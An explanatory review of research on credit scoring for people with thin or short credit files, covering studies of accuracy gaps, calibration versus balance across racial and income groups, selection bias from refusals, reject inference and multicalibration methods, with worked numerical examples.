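A second experiment uses only the credit score. Mistaken refusals then rise to 14.0% for minority applicants and 12.6% for low-income applicants, but by less than a percentage point for the other groups. The other information lenders already gather therefore seems to matter most for people whose scores are least informative.

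These simulations use a simplified market in which lenders compete until they make no profit, don't adjust interest rates to risk, and know how noisy each group's scores are. The model also holds credit files fixed, which may understate the long-run harm from noisy scores. Blattner and Nelson point out that someone refused credit builds up less of a record, which makes their later scores noisier. Nelson's page at Chicago Booth describes related research on this "no history trap", which estimates that most people who don't borrow now would be worth lending to if lenders knew their true risk.

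### A model that narrowed the gap

In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) reach a more hopeful conclusion about better modeling. They compared an unnamed, widely used credit score with their own model, which combines a neural network with boosted decision trees like XGBoost's and uses 79 variables from Experian files on a million households. They trained the model on one quarter's data and tested it on data from two years later, repeating this for every quarter from 2006 to 2016.

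| AUC | Credit score | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by income | 0.735 | 0.855 | 0.120 |
| Other incomes | 0.867 | 0.908 | 0.041 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 | 0.057 |
| 30 and over | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.048 |
| Minority | 0.802 | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Non-minority | 0.864 | 0.910 | 0.046 |

The disadvantaged groups gained the most, though the extra gain for people under 30 was small. The gap fell from 13 points to 5 for low-income borrowers and from 6 points to 3 for minority borrowers.

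Albanesi and Vamossy also ran their own test of how the mix of thin and thick files affects accuracy. They called a file thin if it had less than ten years of history or fewer than three types of credit product, such as cards and car loans. If low-income borrowers had the same mix of files as everyone else, the credit score's AUC for them would rise by 4 points, but the new model's would fall by half a point. For minority borrowers, the score's AUC would rise by 1.9 points and the model's by 0.4. The new model was about as accurate on thin files as on thick ones, so they conclude, "contrary to" Blattner and Nelson, that machine learning can make up for poor data.

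### Whether the two studies disagree

Part of the dispute is about what Blattner and Nelson claimed. They argue that better modeling leaves the gap between groups in place, even though their XGBoost model improved accuracy for marginalized borrowers by about 7 points. Albanesi and Vamossy instead describe them as arguing that machine learning doesn't improve accuracy for those borrowers. Both studies find that models rely on much the same variables for every group.

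The results for the gap still differ. XGBoost narrowed it by less than a point for both minority and low-income applicants, while the newer model narrowed it by 3 points for minority borrowers and 8 for low-income ones. The contrast is sharper in the share of wrongly ranked pairs. XGBoost cut that share by 29% for minority applicants and 34% for others, so the minority group gained proportionally less. In the Experian study, the share fell by 40% for minority applicants and 34% for others.

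| | Blattner and Nelson | Albanesi and Vamossy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Mortgage applicants | Anyone with a credit file |
| Benchmark | VantageScore 3.0 | Unnamed credit score |
| Default | 90 days late on a card, car loan or home-equity line | 90 days late on any debt, excluding collections |
| Minority status | Inferred from name and address | Lives in a ZIP code that is mostly Black or Hispanic |
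| Low income | Lowest quarter | Lowest fifth |
| Test data | Other applicants from the same sample | Borrowers two years after the training data |

The choice of people probably matters most, because the Experian sample includes borrowers who were already in default when the model made its prediction. In an average quarter, 7.8% of people were at least 90 days late on a debt, and 18.4% were 90 days late at some point in the following two years. (The 2019 paper by Albanesi and Vamossy put the two-year figure at about 34%. The newer paper leaves out debts in collection, which may explain the drop.) So up to two-fifths of the defaults could already have been under way. A model trained on this outcome can learn that someone who is 90 days late now will almost certainly count as a default.

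The results fit this explanation. About 93% of the people in the new model's riskiest 6% defaulted, compared with 68% of those in the credit score's riskiest 6%. A default rate above 90% would be surprising if most of the people in the new model's group had been up to date with their payments. Low-income borrowers were also far more likely than others to have a delinquency on file (36% against 13%), so recognizing existing defaults better would raise the AUC most for them. Mortgage applicants probably include fewer people with a delinquency, which would leave Blattner and Nelson's model less room to improve. Albanesi and Vamossy also split each demographic group into people who were current on all their accounts and people with a delinquency, and measured accuracy separately for each. The credit score was clearly less accurate for people with a delinquency, while the new model was almost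 as accurate for them as for everyone else, so its improvement over the score was largest for people with a delinquency.

Albanesi and Vamossy matched part of their data to federal mortgage records and compared how the new model and the credit score ranked borrowers. Relative to others, minority borrowers ranked 1 percentile higher under the new model across all borrowers, but 1.1 percentiles lower in the mortgage sample. Low-income borrowers moved up in both, by 4.5 percentiles across all borrowers and 3 in the mortgage sample. These are changes in rank, not in accuracy, but they show that a new model's benefits for minority borrowers depend on who is in the sample.

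The new model was also trained on more recent data than a commercial score, because its builders retrained it every quarter. The credit score became less accurate around the 2007–2009 crisis, while the new model did not. Some of the new model's advantage may come from recent training data, which a credit-scoring company could use without changing its method.

The two studies suggest that commercial scores of that period left useful information in the files unused, and that lenders could have ranked disadvantaged borrowers noticeably better without collecting new data. It is uncertain how much of the gap this would close, but some of it remained in both studies. The evidence on thin files is weaker than it looks because both studies define them so broadly. Albanesi and Vamossy's definition covers 47% of non-minority borrowers and 93% of low-income ones, most of whom may have years of payments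 on record. The AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts is for VantageScore 3.0, and neither study reports how much better its own model ranks these people.

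## Whether sparse files are scored too harshly or too leniently

A score based on a sparse file is too harsh for anyone safer than the average person with such a file and too lenient for anyone riskier. Scores can also be too harsh or too lenient for whole groups. At the same score, recent immigrants to the United States have tended to default less often than other borrowers, and people from low-income families more often. The same scores can look lenient toward a group when researchers compare people with equal scores, but harsh when they compare people who repaid.

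### One score, two tests

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *Credit Access in the United States*, using an unusually complete dataset. They linked one credit bureau's files on more than 25 million people to race from census answers and parents' income from tax returns. The main sample covers people born from 1978 to 1985. The researchers took each person's 2016 VantageScore 4.0 and checked whether the person fell 90 or more days behind on any account by 2020.

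| | Share who fell behind, among people scoring 650 | Average 2016 score of people who did not fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| White | 47% | 735 |
| Black | 61% | 660 |
| Hispanic | 52% | 699 |
| Asian | 39% | 752 |
| Parents in top fifth by income | 43% | 741 |
| Parents in bottom fifth by income | 54% | 700 |

The middle column tests calibration, which is whether a given score, such as 650, means the same risk for everyone. Among borrowers with the same score, Black borrowers fell behind more often than White borrowers, and people from poor families fell behind more often than people from rich ones. By this test, the score is too lenient toward the groups with lower average scores.

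The right-hand column shows the results of a test of what researchers call balance, which compares the scores of people who had the same outcome. Among those who kept up with their payments, Black people had started with scores 75 points lower than White people, and low-income families had started with scores 41 points lower than high-income families. By this test, the score is too harsh on the same groups.

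The default rates look high for a score of 650, partly because the study followed people for four years, while the score's predictions cover only two, and partly because it counted unpaid bills that had gone to debt collectors. Phone, television and utility bills were the most common source of delinquency among 30-year-olds, followed by medical bills. The differences between groups don't depend on this measure of default, since Bakker and colleagues found similar patterns with other measures of missed payment and among people who had no late payments on file in 2016.

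They conclude that the contents of credit files, rather than VantageScore's formula, produce the miscalibration, because a model of their own gave much the same result. This is a weak check, since VantageScore itself was one of that model's inputs. (The paper also compares people with no late payment at any time from 1997 to 2020 and finds a Black-White gap of 16 points. But it gives the White members of this spotless group an average score of 551, lower than the 591 of White people who fell behind, so the figure needs explaining before anyone relies on it.)

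VantageScore reached the opposite conclusion about the same score in 2022, when it reported almost identical default rates across racial groups. It had inferred race from ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result with ZIP codes but found differences when they used people's own census answers. Part of the problem is that people of different races live in the same ZIP codes. If one set of ZIP codes is 70% Black and 30% White, and another is 10% Black and 90% White, a true gap of 14 points at a score of 650 would appear as a gap of about 8. This mixing alone would not erase the gap, so other differences between neighborhoods probably contributed. Albanesi and Vamossy also used ZIP codes to identify minority borrowers, so their comparisons may understate racial differences for the same reason.

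Mortgage applicants may be different. Blattner and Nelson found no such miscalibration among them, and Bakker and colleagues suggest that mortgage lenders screen applicants using facts the score leaves out. A difference in default rates at the same score also does not prove that a formula favors one group, since noise in the scores alone can produce it.

### Why both results hold at once

The two tests can produce opposite results whenever one group defaults more often than another. In this invented example, a lender sorts 1,000 people from each of two groups into high and low scores.

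| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 800 | 400 |
| Defaults among them | 40 (5%) | 32 (8%) |
| People with a low score | 200 | 600 |
| Defaults among them | 60 (30%) | 240 (40%) |
| People who repay | 900 | 728 |
| Repayers who had a low score | 140 (16%) | 360 (49%) |

At either score, members of group B default more often than members of group A, so the lender underestimates their risk. Yet reliable payers in group B are three times as likely as those in group A to have a low score, because a larger share of people in group B have files that resemble those of defaulters.

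Fixing either problem makes the other worse. To calibrate the scores, the lender would have to lower some of group B's, which would leave more of its reliable payers with low scores. Bakker and colleagues estimate that using all the predictive information in race would widen the average Black-White score gap from about 100 points to about 130. To treat reliable payers in both groups equally, the lender would instead have to move about 410 people in group B from low scores to high. If it picked them at random, the default rate among group B's high scorers would rise from 8% to about 24%, compared with 5% in group A.

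A short calculation shows that this conflict is not peculiar to the example. Take a calibrated score and a group with default rate p. Let a be the average predicted risk of the people who go on to default, and b the average for those who repay. Since the predictions are right on average,

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

which rearranges to

p ÷ (1 − p) = b ÷ (1 − a)

If a and b are the same in two groups, the right-hand side is the same too, so the groups must have the same default rate. The only exception is a perfect model, for which a is 1 and b is 0. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published a proof of this conflict in 2016.

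The same equation implies that a calibrated model can score people with thin and thick files differently even when the two groups are equally risky. Suppose 10% of each group defaults. For people with thick files, the model gives 800 of every 1,000 a risk of 2.5% and the other 200 a risk of 40%. For people with nearly empty files, it gives everyone a risk of 10%.

| Average predicted risk | Thick files | Nearly empty files |
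|---|---|---|
| People who repay | 7.5% | 10% |
| People who default | 32.5% | 10% |

Both sets of predictions pass a calibration test, but people with nearly empty files who repay look riskier than they would with a full history, and those who default look much safer. In this sense sparse files are scored both too harshly and too leniently, and the errors average to zero across the whole group.

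### What race and family income reveal about thin files

Race and parental income do not measure how much a credit file contains. By age 30, Black people in Bakker and colleagues' data had an average of 10 accounts, and White people had 11. About 94% of Black people had a credit file at that age, compared with 91% of the whole population. A difference of one account seems unlikely to produce a 14-point difference in default rates at the same score.

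Averages might hide a larger difference among people with very few accounts. Among Blattner and Nelson's mortgage applicants, members of minority groups were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. But Bakker and colleagues tested calibration by background and age, not by number of accounts, so their results don't show whether thin files themselves are scored too high or too low.

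Their results by age come closest. The racial gap in default at a given score was widest in people's early to mid twenties, when files are short. It narrowed by age 30, as missed payments entered the record, and then stayed about the same for the rest of people's lives. This fits the idea that short files lump together people with different risks, and that longer files distinguish some of them. The remaining gap must have another cause, since people in their fifties usually have plenty of history.

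These results also compare young people only with one another, so they can't show whether lenders receive scores that are too high for 22-year-olds in general. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) compared young people with older people. Federal Reserve staff took a national sample of 301,536 credit records from June 2003, matched them to Social Security data on age, race and country of birth, and looked at the same records again 18 months later. They tested two commercial scores and one they had built. People under 30 defaulted more often than two of the three scores predicted, but did better than the third predicted on some measures. Whether young people are generally scored too leniently therefore seems to depend on the formula.

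The sample also left out the people with the least data. About 69,000 records, or 23%, lacked at least one of the two commercial scores, and the Federal Reserve excluded them from most of its analysis. Black people, younger people and residents of poorer neighborhoods were less likely to have scores.

### Immigrants who arrive with blank files

Recent immigrants provide a more direct test of what happens when a file is short. Someone who moves to the United States at 28 may have borrowed and repaid for ten years abroad, but US credit bureaus generally have no record of it.

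The Federal Reserve found that recent immigrants repaid better than their scores predicted. It attributed this to their US files looking like those of young people, who tend to repay less well. A model that can't tell the two groups apart gives both the same score. Suppose that 900 young people with a 12% risk of default and 100 recent immigrants with a 6% risk all have similar short files. A calibrated model would predict an 11.4% risk for everyone. This overstates the immigrants' risk by 5.4 percentage points but understates the young people's by only 0.6. Because there are nine times as many young people, the errors cancel out, so checking short files as a whole would not reveal them.

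In a model built by the Federal Reserve's staff, the average age of a person's accounts lowered the scores of recent immigrants and young people, but it also helped predict default. When the staff removed this variable from their model for people with clean records, recent immigrants gained 6.7 points on a scale of 1 to 100, and people under 30 gained 5.4. But the variable predicted default even among people of the same age. When the staff re-estimated the model so that the variable could not act as a proxy for age, its weight grew and both groups' scores fell. Dropping it would therefore have raised immigrants' scores but made predictions worse for others. The Federal Reserve instead suggested collecting more data, such as rent payments and credit records from immigrants' home countries.

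Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins (2025), in *Immigration and Credit in America*, followed immigrants for much longer, using monthly TransUnion data from 2000 to 2024 on 6.1 million people born from 1975 to 1987. Credit files don't record immigration, but until 2011 the government issued Social Security numbers in a known order, so the first five digits show roughly when a person received one. People who first get a number at 21 or later are mostly immigrants. The researchers classed about 344,000 people as having immigrated in their twenties. The study leaves out anyone without a Social Security number, including immigrants without legal status, and anyone who arrived as a child or after 29.

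The immigrants got their first credit reports at an average age of 25, compared with 20 for everyone else. Even so, at age 30 they scored 27 points higher than non-immigrants with the same birth year and initial ZIP code, and by 40 the difference was 33 points. They missed fewer payments and used less of the credit available on their cards, which more than made up for their shorter credit histories.

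Immigrants' scores at 30 may still have been slightly too low. Among people with the same score and ZIP code at that age, immigrants were 1.4 percentage points less likely than non-immigrants to have become seriously delinquent by 37, or about 5% below the non-immigrant rate of 27.2%. The Federal Reserve found a difference in the same direction using older data and different scores.

The size of the error did not vary with age at immigration. Someone who arrived at 29 would have had about a year of US credit history by 30, and someone who arrived at 21 about nine years. If short histories alone made scores too harsh, the later arrivals should have outperformed their scores by more. This is probably the best evidence here on the effect of file length itself. However, it covers only people who already had a score at 30, and those who get one within a year of arriving may be unusually good risks.

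Cookson and colleagues also found that people's first scores usually take one of a few values, because a new file contains little to distinguish one person from another. Scores spread out as good and bad events accumulate. Early on, immigrants were therefore less likely than others their age to have very high scores, even though their average score was higher.

Higher scores did not bring immigrants equal access to credit. By age 37, they were 13 percentage points less likely than non-immigrants to have ever had an auto loan and 7 points less likely to have had a mortgage, though they had caught up in credit cards. The gaps in auto loans and mortgages remained among people with the same score at age 30, so scores that are slightly too low can explain little of them.

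Choice may explain some of the gap. In a national survey, immigrants were more negative than others about borrowing to buy a car, though no more averse to debt in general. They also applied for credit slightly less often in their thirties, but they had applied more often in their twenties, and earlier refusals may have discouraged some of them. Emigration did not explain the gap, which persisted among people still in the data in 2024.

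To compare more similar people, the study paired immigrants who were born in the same year but arrived one year apart. Thirteen years later, the later arrivals were 0.9 percentage points less likely to have had a mortgage and 0.5 points less likely to have had an auto loan. The authors don't treat this as proof that the lost year caused the difference, but it is what one would expect if lenders consider the length of an applicant's history directly as well as the score. A lender that does so may penalize a short file even when the score is fair. Access may also have changed since the data end. In June 2026, the CFPB advised lenders to count immigration status against an applicant's ability to repay, according to *Top 10 Reasons Why Recent Trump Administration Efforts to Debank Immigrants* (2026), a brief from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.

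### How refusals hide mistakes

Lenders see repayment outcomes only for applicants they approve, a problem known as selective labels. This makes overly harsh scores harder to notice than overly lenient ones, because a lender sees when approved borrowers default but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with a predicted risk below 10% and receives 10,000 applications a year. All the numbers are invented.

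| Kind of file | Applicants | Predicted risk | True risk | Decision | Defaults seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history | 8,000 | 5% | 5% | Approve | 400 |
| One recent credit card | 1,000 | 6% | 12% | Approve | 120 |
| One recent store account | 1,000 | 20% | 8% | Refuse | None |

When the loans end, an auditor compares predictions with outcomes. For people with one credit card, the model predicted 60 defaults and 120 occurred, so the lender raises their predicted risk to 12% and stops approving them. From then on, everyone it approves has a long history, 5% of them default as predicted, and the model passes every audit. The lender keeps refusing 1,000 people with store accounts each year, of whom 920 would have repaid. Checking thin files separately would not help, because the lender no longer lends to anyone with a thin file.

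The mistaken 20% could have come from chance. If the model had learned about store accounts from 20 earlier borrowers with a true risk of 8%, the chance of seeing four or more defaults would be about 7%. A lender that had estimated the risk of 30 such kinds of file, each from a sample of 20, could expect to overestimate about two of them this badly. It would underestimate others, but it would lend to those applicants and their defaults would correct the estimate, so the errors that remained over time would mostly be overestimates of risk.

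Refusals can also make a model too lenient. For example, a loan officer might see 1,000 applicants with identical thin files, approve the 400 who have savings, and refuse the 600 who don't. If 5% of the first group default and 15% of the second would have, the lender records 20 defaults on 400 loans. A model trained on those loans using only credit files will estimate a 5% risk for all such applicants, although the true average is 11%. If the lender then replaces the loan officer with the model, its losses on this group will be more than twice what it expects.

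Some of the 1.4-point difference in delinquency for immigrants could reflect lenders' caution rather than scores that were too low. If lenders were stricter with immigrants than with other people who had the same score, the immigrants who got loans would be safer than those who did not. The Federal Reserve acknowledged a similar limitation, since it could observe performance only on credit that people had received. It expected that those who were refused would have done worse.

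Selection by lenders affects Bakker and colleagues' results less, because people can fall behind on a phone or hospital bill without any lender having approved them. However, whether someone pays such bills is a weaker indicator of whether they would repay a loan.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders have long tried to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, using a family of methods called reject inference. One method gives extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. If a lender approved 400 of 1,000 people with the same file, it counts each of the 400 as two and a half people. This works if the approved and refused applicants were equally risky. In the example with the loan officer they were not, so the weighted default rate would still be 5% instead of the correct 11%. The method cannot be used for the people with store accounts,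 because the lender approved none of them.

Another method uses the existing model to label the refused applicants and then trains a new model on all applicants, approved and refused. In the store-account example, the old model predicts a 20% risk, so the lender marks 200 of the 1,000 refused applicants as defaulters. The new model, trained on these labels, also predicts a 20% risk, because the added data contain no new evidence about whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Some lenders assume that refused applicants are riskier than approved ones with the same predicted risk, which would help in the loan officer's case but make the error about store accounts worse.

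These methods need an assumption, however much they are refined. The lender has never lent to people with store accounts, so its records would be the same whether their true risk was 8% or 20%. To find out, it needs information from outside those records. It could look up how refused applicants repaid other lenders, as Blattner and Nelson did, or approve a few of them at random.

In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could test corrections on a sample that represented all applicants, because a lender had granted loans in a randomized trial. They developed a more cautious form of self-labeling that adds only selected refused applicants to the training data. They also proposed evaluating a finished model by treating the outcomes of refused applicants as uncertain, instead of ignoring those applicants.

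They concluded that reject inference could improve a model's predictions only modestly. Correcting the evaluation was more promising, and it raised profit by up to 8% when they used it to decide what share of applicants to accept. A lender may therefore gain more from accurately estimating how its model performs on all applicants than from retraining the model on guesses about whether refused applicants would have repaid. But the corrected evaluation needs a starting estimate of how likely refused applicants are to default. For people with store accounts, the lender's only estimate would be the same 20% that led it to refuse them.

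## Whether checking calibration by subgroup can flag them

If scores overstate or understate the risk of a whole group, its default rate will differ from the predicted rate. A lender with enough past loans can measure the difference, so calibration by subgroup is a natural warning sign to test first.

### Measuring calibration within a group

To check calibration among people with thin files, a lender sorts its past borrowers with such files into bins by predicted risk. In each bin, it compares the average prediction with the share who defaulted. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and gives more weight to fuller bins:

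ECE = Σ (nₖ ÷ n) × |average predictionₖ − default rateₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of people in bin k and n is the number in the whole group. Suppose a lender has 2,000 past borrowers with thin files.

| Predicted risk | Borrowers | Average prediction | Defaults | Default rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 1,000 | 3% | 40 | 4% | 1 point |
| 5% to 10% | 600 | 7% | 54 | 9% | 2 points |
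| 10% to 20% | 400 | 14% | 48 | 12% | 2 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 2, or 1.5 percentage points. Because it ignores the direction of errors, it doesn't show that the model understates risk in the first two bins and overstates it in the third.

The result also depends on the choice of bins. If the lender merges the last two, their errors nearly cancel, and the merged bin has an average prediction of 9.8% and a default rate of 10.2%. The ECE falls to 0.7 points, although no prediction has changed. Many researchers use ten bins of equal width, which puts everyone with a predicted risk below 10% into a single bin. In a portfolio where about 5% of people default, that bin would hold most borrowers.

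### How many borrowers a check needs

A default rate measured on a few hundred people is only an estimate. The number of borrowers needed to pin down a true rate of 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825

A lender therefore needs about 1,800 people in each cell (one risk bin of one group) for a margin of one point. With 500 people the margin is 1.9 points, and a margin of half a point takes about 7,300. Riskier bins need more people, and at a default rate of 20% a one-point margin takes about 6,100. Taken one at a time, none of the gaps in the table above is clearly larger than chance could produce.

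VantageScore's sample of about a million thin files is large enough for such checks. A lender that makes 2,000 loans a year to people with thin files would need several years of loans to check even a few bins, and it has to wait up to two years to see how each loan turns out.

Chance also raises the ECE, because a random gap in either direction counts as error. Suppose a lender checks a perfectly calibrated model on ten bins of 200 people each, all with risks near 5%. The ECE would average about 1.2 percentage points. With 20,000 people in each bin, it would average about 0.12 points. A small group will therefore tend to look worse calibrated than the whole population even when it is not.

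A lender that checks many groups will also get false alarms. If it tests 20 separate groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a measure that avoids fixed bins and accounts for noise. Within each group, they order people by predicted risk and find the range of predictions over which the gaps between predicted and actual outcomes add up to the largest total. They then divide that total by the random variation expected in a group of that size, and report the result for the worst group. They found that without the division, the measure was mostly noise.

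But the division makes errors in small groups hard to detect. If a model predicts 5% for a group that defaults at 7%, the error is about 18 times the expected random variation in a group of 40,000 but less than twice the expected variation in a group of 400. The measure averages about 1.6 on this scale for a perfectly calibrated model, so the lender could not tell the smaller group's error from chance, even though the model misjudges its members just as badly.

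### Correcting many overlapping groups

Someone with a thin file may also have a car loan, a recent late payment and a new address. If the lender adjusts the predictions for one of these groups, it may spoil them for another. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated in every group on a list at once, however much the groups overlap. Their algorithm works as follows:

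1. Start with any set of predictions, such as those of the lender's current model.
2. Pick a group from the list and a bin of predicted risk. If enough people belong to both, compare their average prediction with their actual default rate.
3. If the two differ by more than a chosen tolerance, add the difference to the prediction of everyone in that cell.
4. Repeat until no large enough cell is off by more than the tolerance.

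Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for everyone in three sets of 500 people. The columns below show each set's true risk and the prediction after each correction. The last column adds up the squared differences between each person's predicted and true risk.

| Correction | Thin file, car loan (true risk 14%) | Thin file, no car loan (18%) | Thicker file, car loan (8%) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
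| None yet | 10% | 10% | 10% | 4.2 |
| Raise thin files at 10% by 6 points | 16% | 16% | 10% | 0.6 |
| Lower car loans at 10% by 2 points | 16% | 16% | 8% | 0.4 |
| Lower car loans at 16% by 2 points | 14% | 16% | 8% | 0.2 |
| Raise thin files at 16% by 2 points | 14% | 18% | 8% | 0 |

The first correction fixes the average prediction for thin files but makes the prediction too high for those with a car loan. A later correction fixes this.

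The process stops because every correction brings the predictions closer to the truth overall. Let e be the gap between a person's true risk and their prediction, and δ the correction. The person's squared error changes from e² to (e − δ)², a fall of 2eδ − δ². Across a cell of n people, the average of e is δ, since the lender chose the correction to match the average gap. The total fall is therefore

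2nδ² − nδ² = nδ²

The first correction in the table lowers the total by 1,000 × 0.06², or 3.6. Because the algorithm skips small cells and small gaps, every correction lowers the total by at least a set amount. The total can't go below zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop. The lender needs to know only the default rate of each cell, not any individual's true risk.

The lender estimates those rates from a limited number of loans. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a certain number of past outcomes is sufficient, and this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from 1,000 groups to 2,000 raises it by about 10%. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, and halving the share of people in the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8. Under this guarantee, a lender can add groups with little extra data but needs much more to make accurate predictions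 for rare kinds of file.

Corrections also move people between bins, so each check depends on the results of earlier ones. A lender that keeps testing on the same loans may correct for coincidences in them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk by adding random noise to the measured rates, a technique from research on data privacy.

### Whether the correction helps in practice

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models of tabular data. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset and recorded the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group.

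Models that were well calibrated overall, such as logistic regression and random forests, were usually close to multicalibrated too. On data about credit card defaults in Taiwan, correcting such models lowered the worst group's error by at most 0.01. The improvement was larger on US mortgage data, at 0.03 to 0.07, but the outcome there was whether the lender accepted the application, not whether the borrower repaid.

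Models with poor overall calibration often improved by 0.05 or more, but in many cases isotonic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well. It fits one rising curve that converts predictions into observed rates and uses the same curve for every group. A lender that hasn't done this basic recalibration should probably start there.

Multicalibration can also reduce accuracy, because the lender has to set aside some loans for corrections instead of using them to train the model. On the mortgage data, the worst group's error was lowest when Hansen and colleagues reserved 40% of the training data for corrections, but accuracy was highest when they reserved 10%. Choosing the lower error lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration need not make predictions noticeably less accurate, but their result does not account for the effect of diverting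 scarce data from training.

For small groups, whether a correction seems to work can depend on the measure used. In one test on medical data, a multicalibration algorithm cut the worst group's ECE for a decision tree from 0.261 to 0.156. On a smoothed measure that doesn't use bins, the error barely changed, from 0.166 to 0.155.

*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* attributes part of the difficulty to these algorithms repeatedly rounding predictions into bins. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Meta that avoids both the bins and the list of groups. The user names features, such as age or number of accounts, and the method trains boosted decision trees on those features and the model's current prediction to learn where the prediction is too high or too low. It then repeats this with the corrected predictions until they stop improving on held-out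 data.

Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of its models. In live tests on 27 of them, it beat the company's existing method, which fits one curve for everyone, on 24. In an offline comparison of 120 models, it lowered the ECE of 86% of them, with a median fall of 54%. For the worst-affected tenth of models, the ECE rose by about 8% or more, which Tax and colleagues mostly attribute to mistakes in how engineers had set up the data. They don't identify any of the models as lending models.

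On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced a noise-adjusted measure of multicalibration error by 56% on average when the researchers tested a very large set of groups, compared with about 10% for isotonic regression and about 1% for the original 2017 algorithm. On the smaller lists of groups that Hansen and colleagues had used, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for the 2017 algorithm.

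These results look more favorable to multicalibration than those of the earlier study, probably in part because the datasets are larger. Several of the 11 datasets have over a million records, and on the largest, with 3.2 million, the error fell by 93%. With that much data, even a small error can be distinguished from noise, so there is more measurable error to remove. On the Taiwanese credit card data, which has 30,000 customers, MCGrad reduced the error by 4%.

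In both studies, therefore, multicalibration achieved little on the one dataset that records actual defaults. But that dataset is a poor test for thin files, because every customer in it has the same length of recorded history, six months of bills and payments.

Corrections can also make predictions worse in small groups. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, compare a group of three people with a group of 100, where nobody in either group has some trait. The observed rate is 0% in both, but only the larger group is good evidence that the trait is rare. They suggest estimating the rate as (K + 1) ÷ (N + 2), where K of N people have the trait. This gives 20% for the smaller group and about 1% for the larger one.

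The formula pulls estimates for small groups toward 50%, which is far too high for most loans. A lender could instead pull them toward its overall default rate. If that rate is 5% and the lender gives it the weight of 20 borrowers, three repaid loans with no defaults lower the estimate only to 1 ÷ 23, or 4.3%, while 100 lower it to 1 ÷ 120, or 0.8%.

O'Neill and Costello also tested a published multicalibration method on data from a bank's marketing campaign. In one group of 737 people, five (0.7%) had accepted the bank's offer, but the method's predictions for all 737 were above the overall acceptance rate of roughly 12%. The method had adjusted only for age and marital status, and the researchers suspect its corrections for other, overlapping groups overshot.

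They report that the method's predictions contradicted the evidence in 43% of the subgroups they examined. That figure overstates the calibration problem, because they first converted each probability into a yes or no. A correct prediction of 13% became a "yes" for everyone who received it, although 87% of those people would say no.

### A thin-file study without credit files

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, by Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, reports that calibration held up in a thin-file subgroup. However, the study may not provide the missing test, because its African data contain neither credit files nor loans. They come from household surveys in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, and the outcome is whether the respondent has a bank account.

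The 2.4% rate in the subgroup is therefore the share who had an account, although one of the paper's tables labels such figures as default rates. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that they use account ownership to represent a lender's decision about whom to consider at all, and they warn against treating it as a measure of approved borrowers' default risk.

The subgroup does not lack data either, because the model used the same ten facts about every respondent, with no missing values. The researchers defined the subgroup as the people who scored lowest on an index of education, phone access and formal employment. This index identifies people who are poorly served by banks, which is a different problem from having a short record.

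The result is weak even as a test of calibration for account ownership. About 37 of the 1,559 people in the subgroup had an account. The model's ECE there is 2.8 percentage points, which is worse than the ECE from predicting zero for everyone.

The study used ten bins of equal width, so most of the subgroup probably fell into the lowest one. If they did, and the errors there were in the same direction, the model predicted that about 5% of them had an account, twice the true share. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because in a group of this size with so few account holders, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 1 point at most.

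The paper also reports the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each prediction and the outcome (0 or 1). The model's score in the subgroup was 0.023. Predicting 2.4% for everyone would also have scored 0.023 (0.024 × 0.976). The model ranked people well, but its probabilities were about as far from the outcomes as a single prediction for the whole group would have been.

The paper has better evidence for the narrower claim that its two comparison models had much larger calibration errors in the subgroup, with ECEs of 10.9 and 8.7 percentage points. In the full sample, most of the improvement came from ordinary recalibration, which fits one curve to everyone's predictions. This supports Hansen and colleagues' finding that simple recalibration often produces much of the improvement, but it provides no evidence about whether scores are calibrated for people with thin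 credit files.

### File thickness as the group

A lender can run the missing test itself by grouping people by file thickness. The number and age of a person's accounts are already in the file, so the lender doesn't have to infer who belongs in each group, as researchers do when they infer race from ZIP codes. It could check whether people with one or two accounts, or with less than a year of history, default as often as predicted, and correct their predictions if they don't.

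Subgroups can also combine file thickness with other facts. In the earlier example, 900 young people and 100 recent immigrants had similar short files, and the model predicted a risk of 11.4% for everyone, while the immigrants' true risk was 6%. A lender that knew how long each applicant had lived in the country could check the immigrants separately. With 100 immigrants, the gap would be about 1.7 standard errors, which chance could explain. With 400, it would be 3.4 standard errors, and the lender could be fairly confident the error was real. A lender can thus detect large errors with far fewer than 1,800 people.

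Checking calibration by subgroup requires borrowers whose outcomes the lender has seen, so it can't flag overconfident predictions for kinds of credit file that the lender always refuses. These subgroups should at least be labelled as untested, because an untested prediction is easy to mistake for one that has passed the check.

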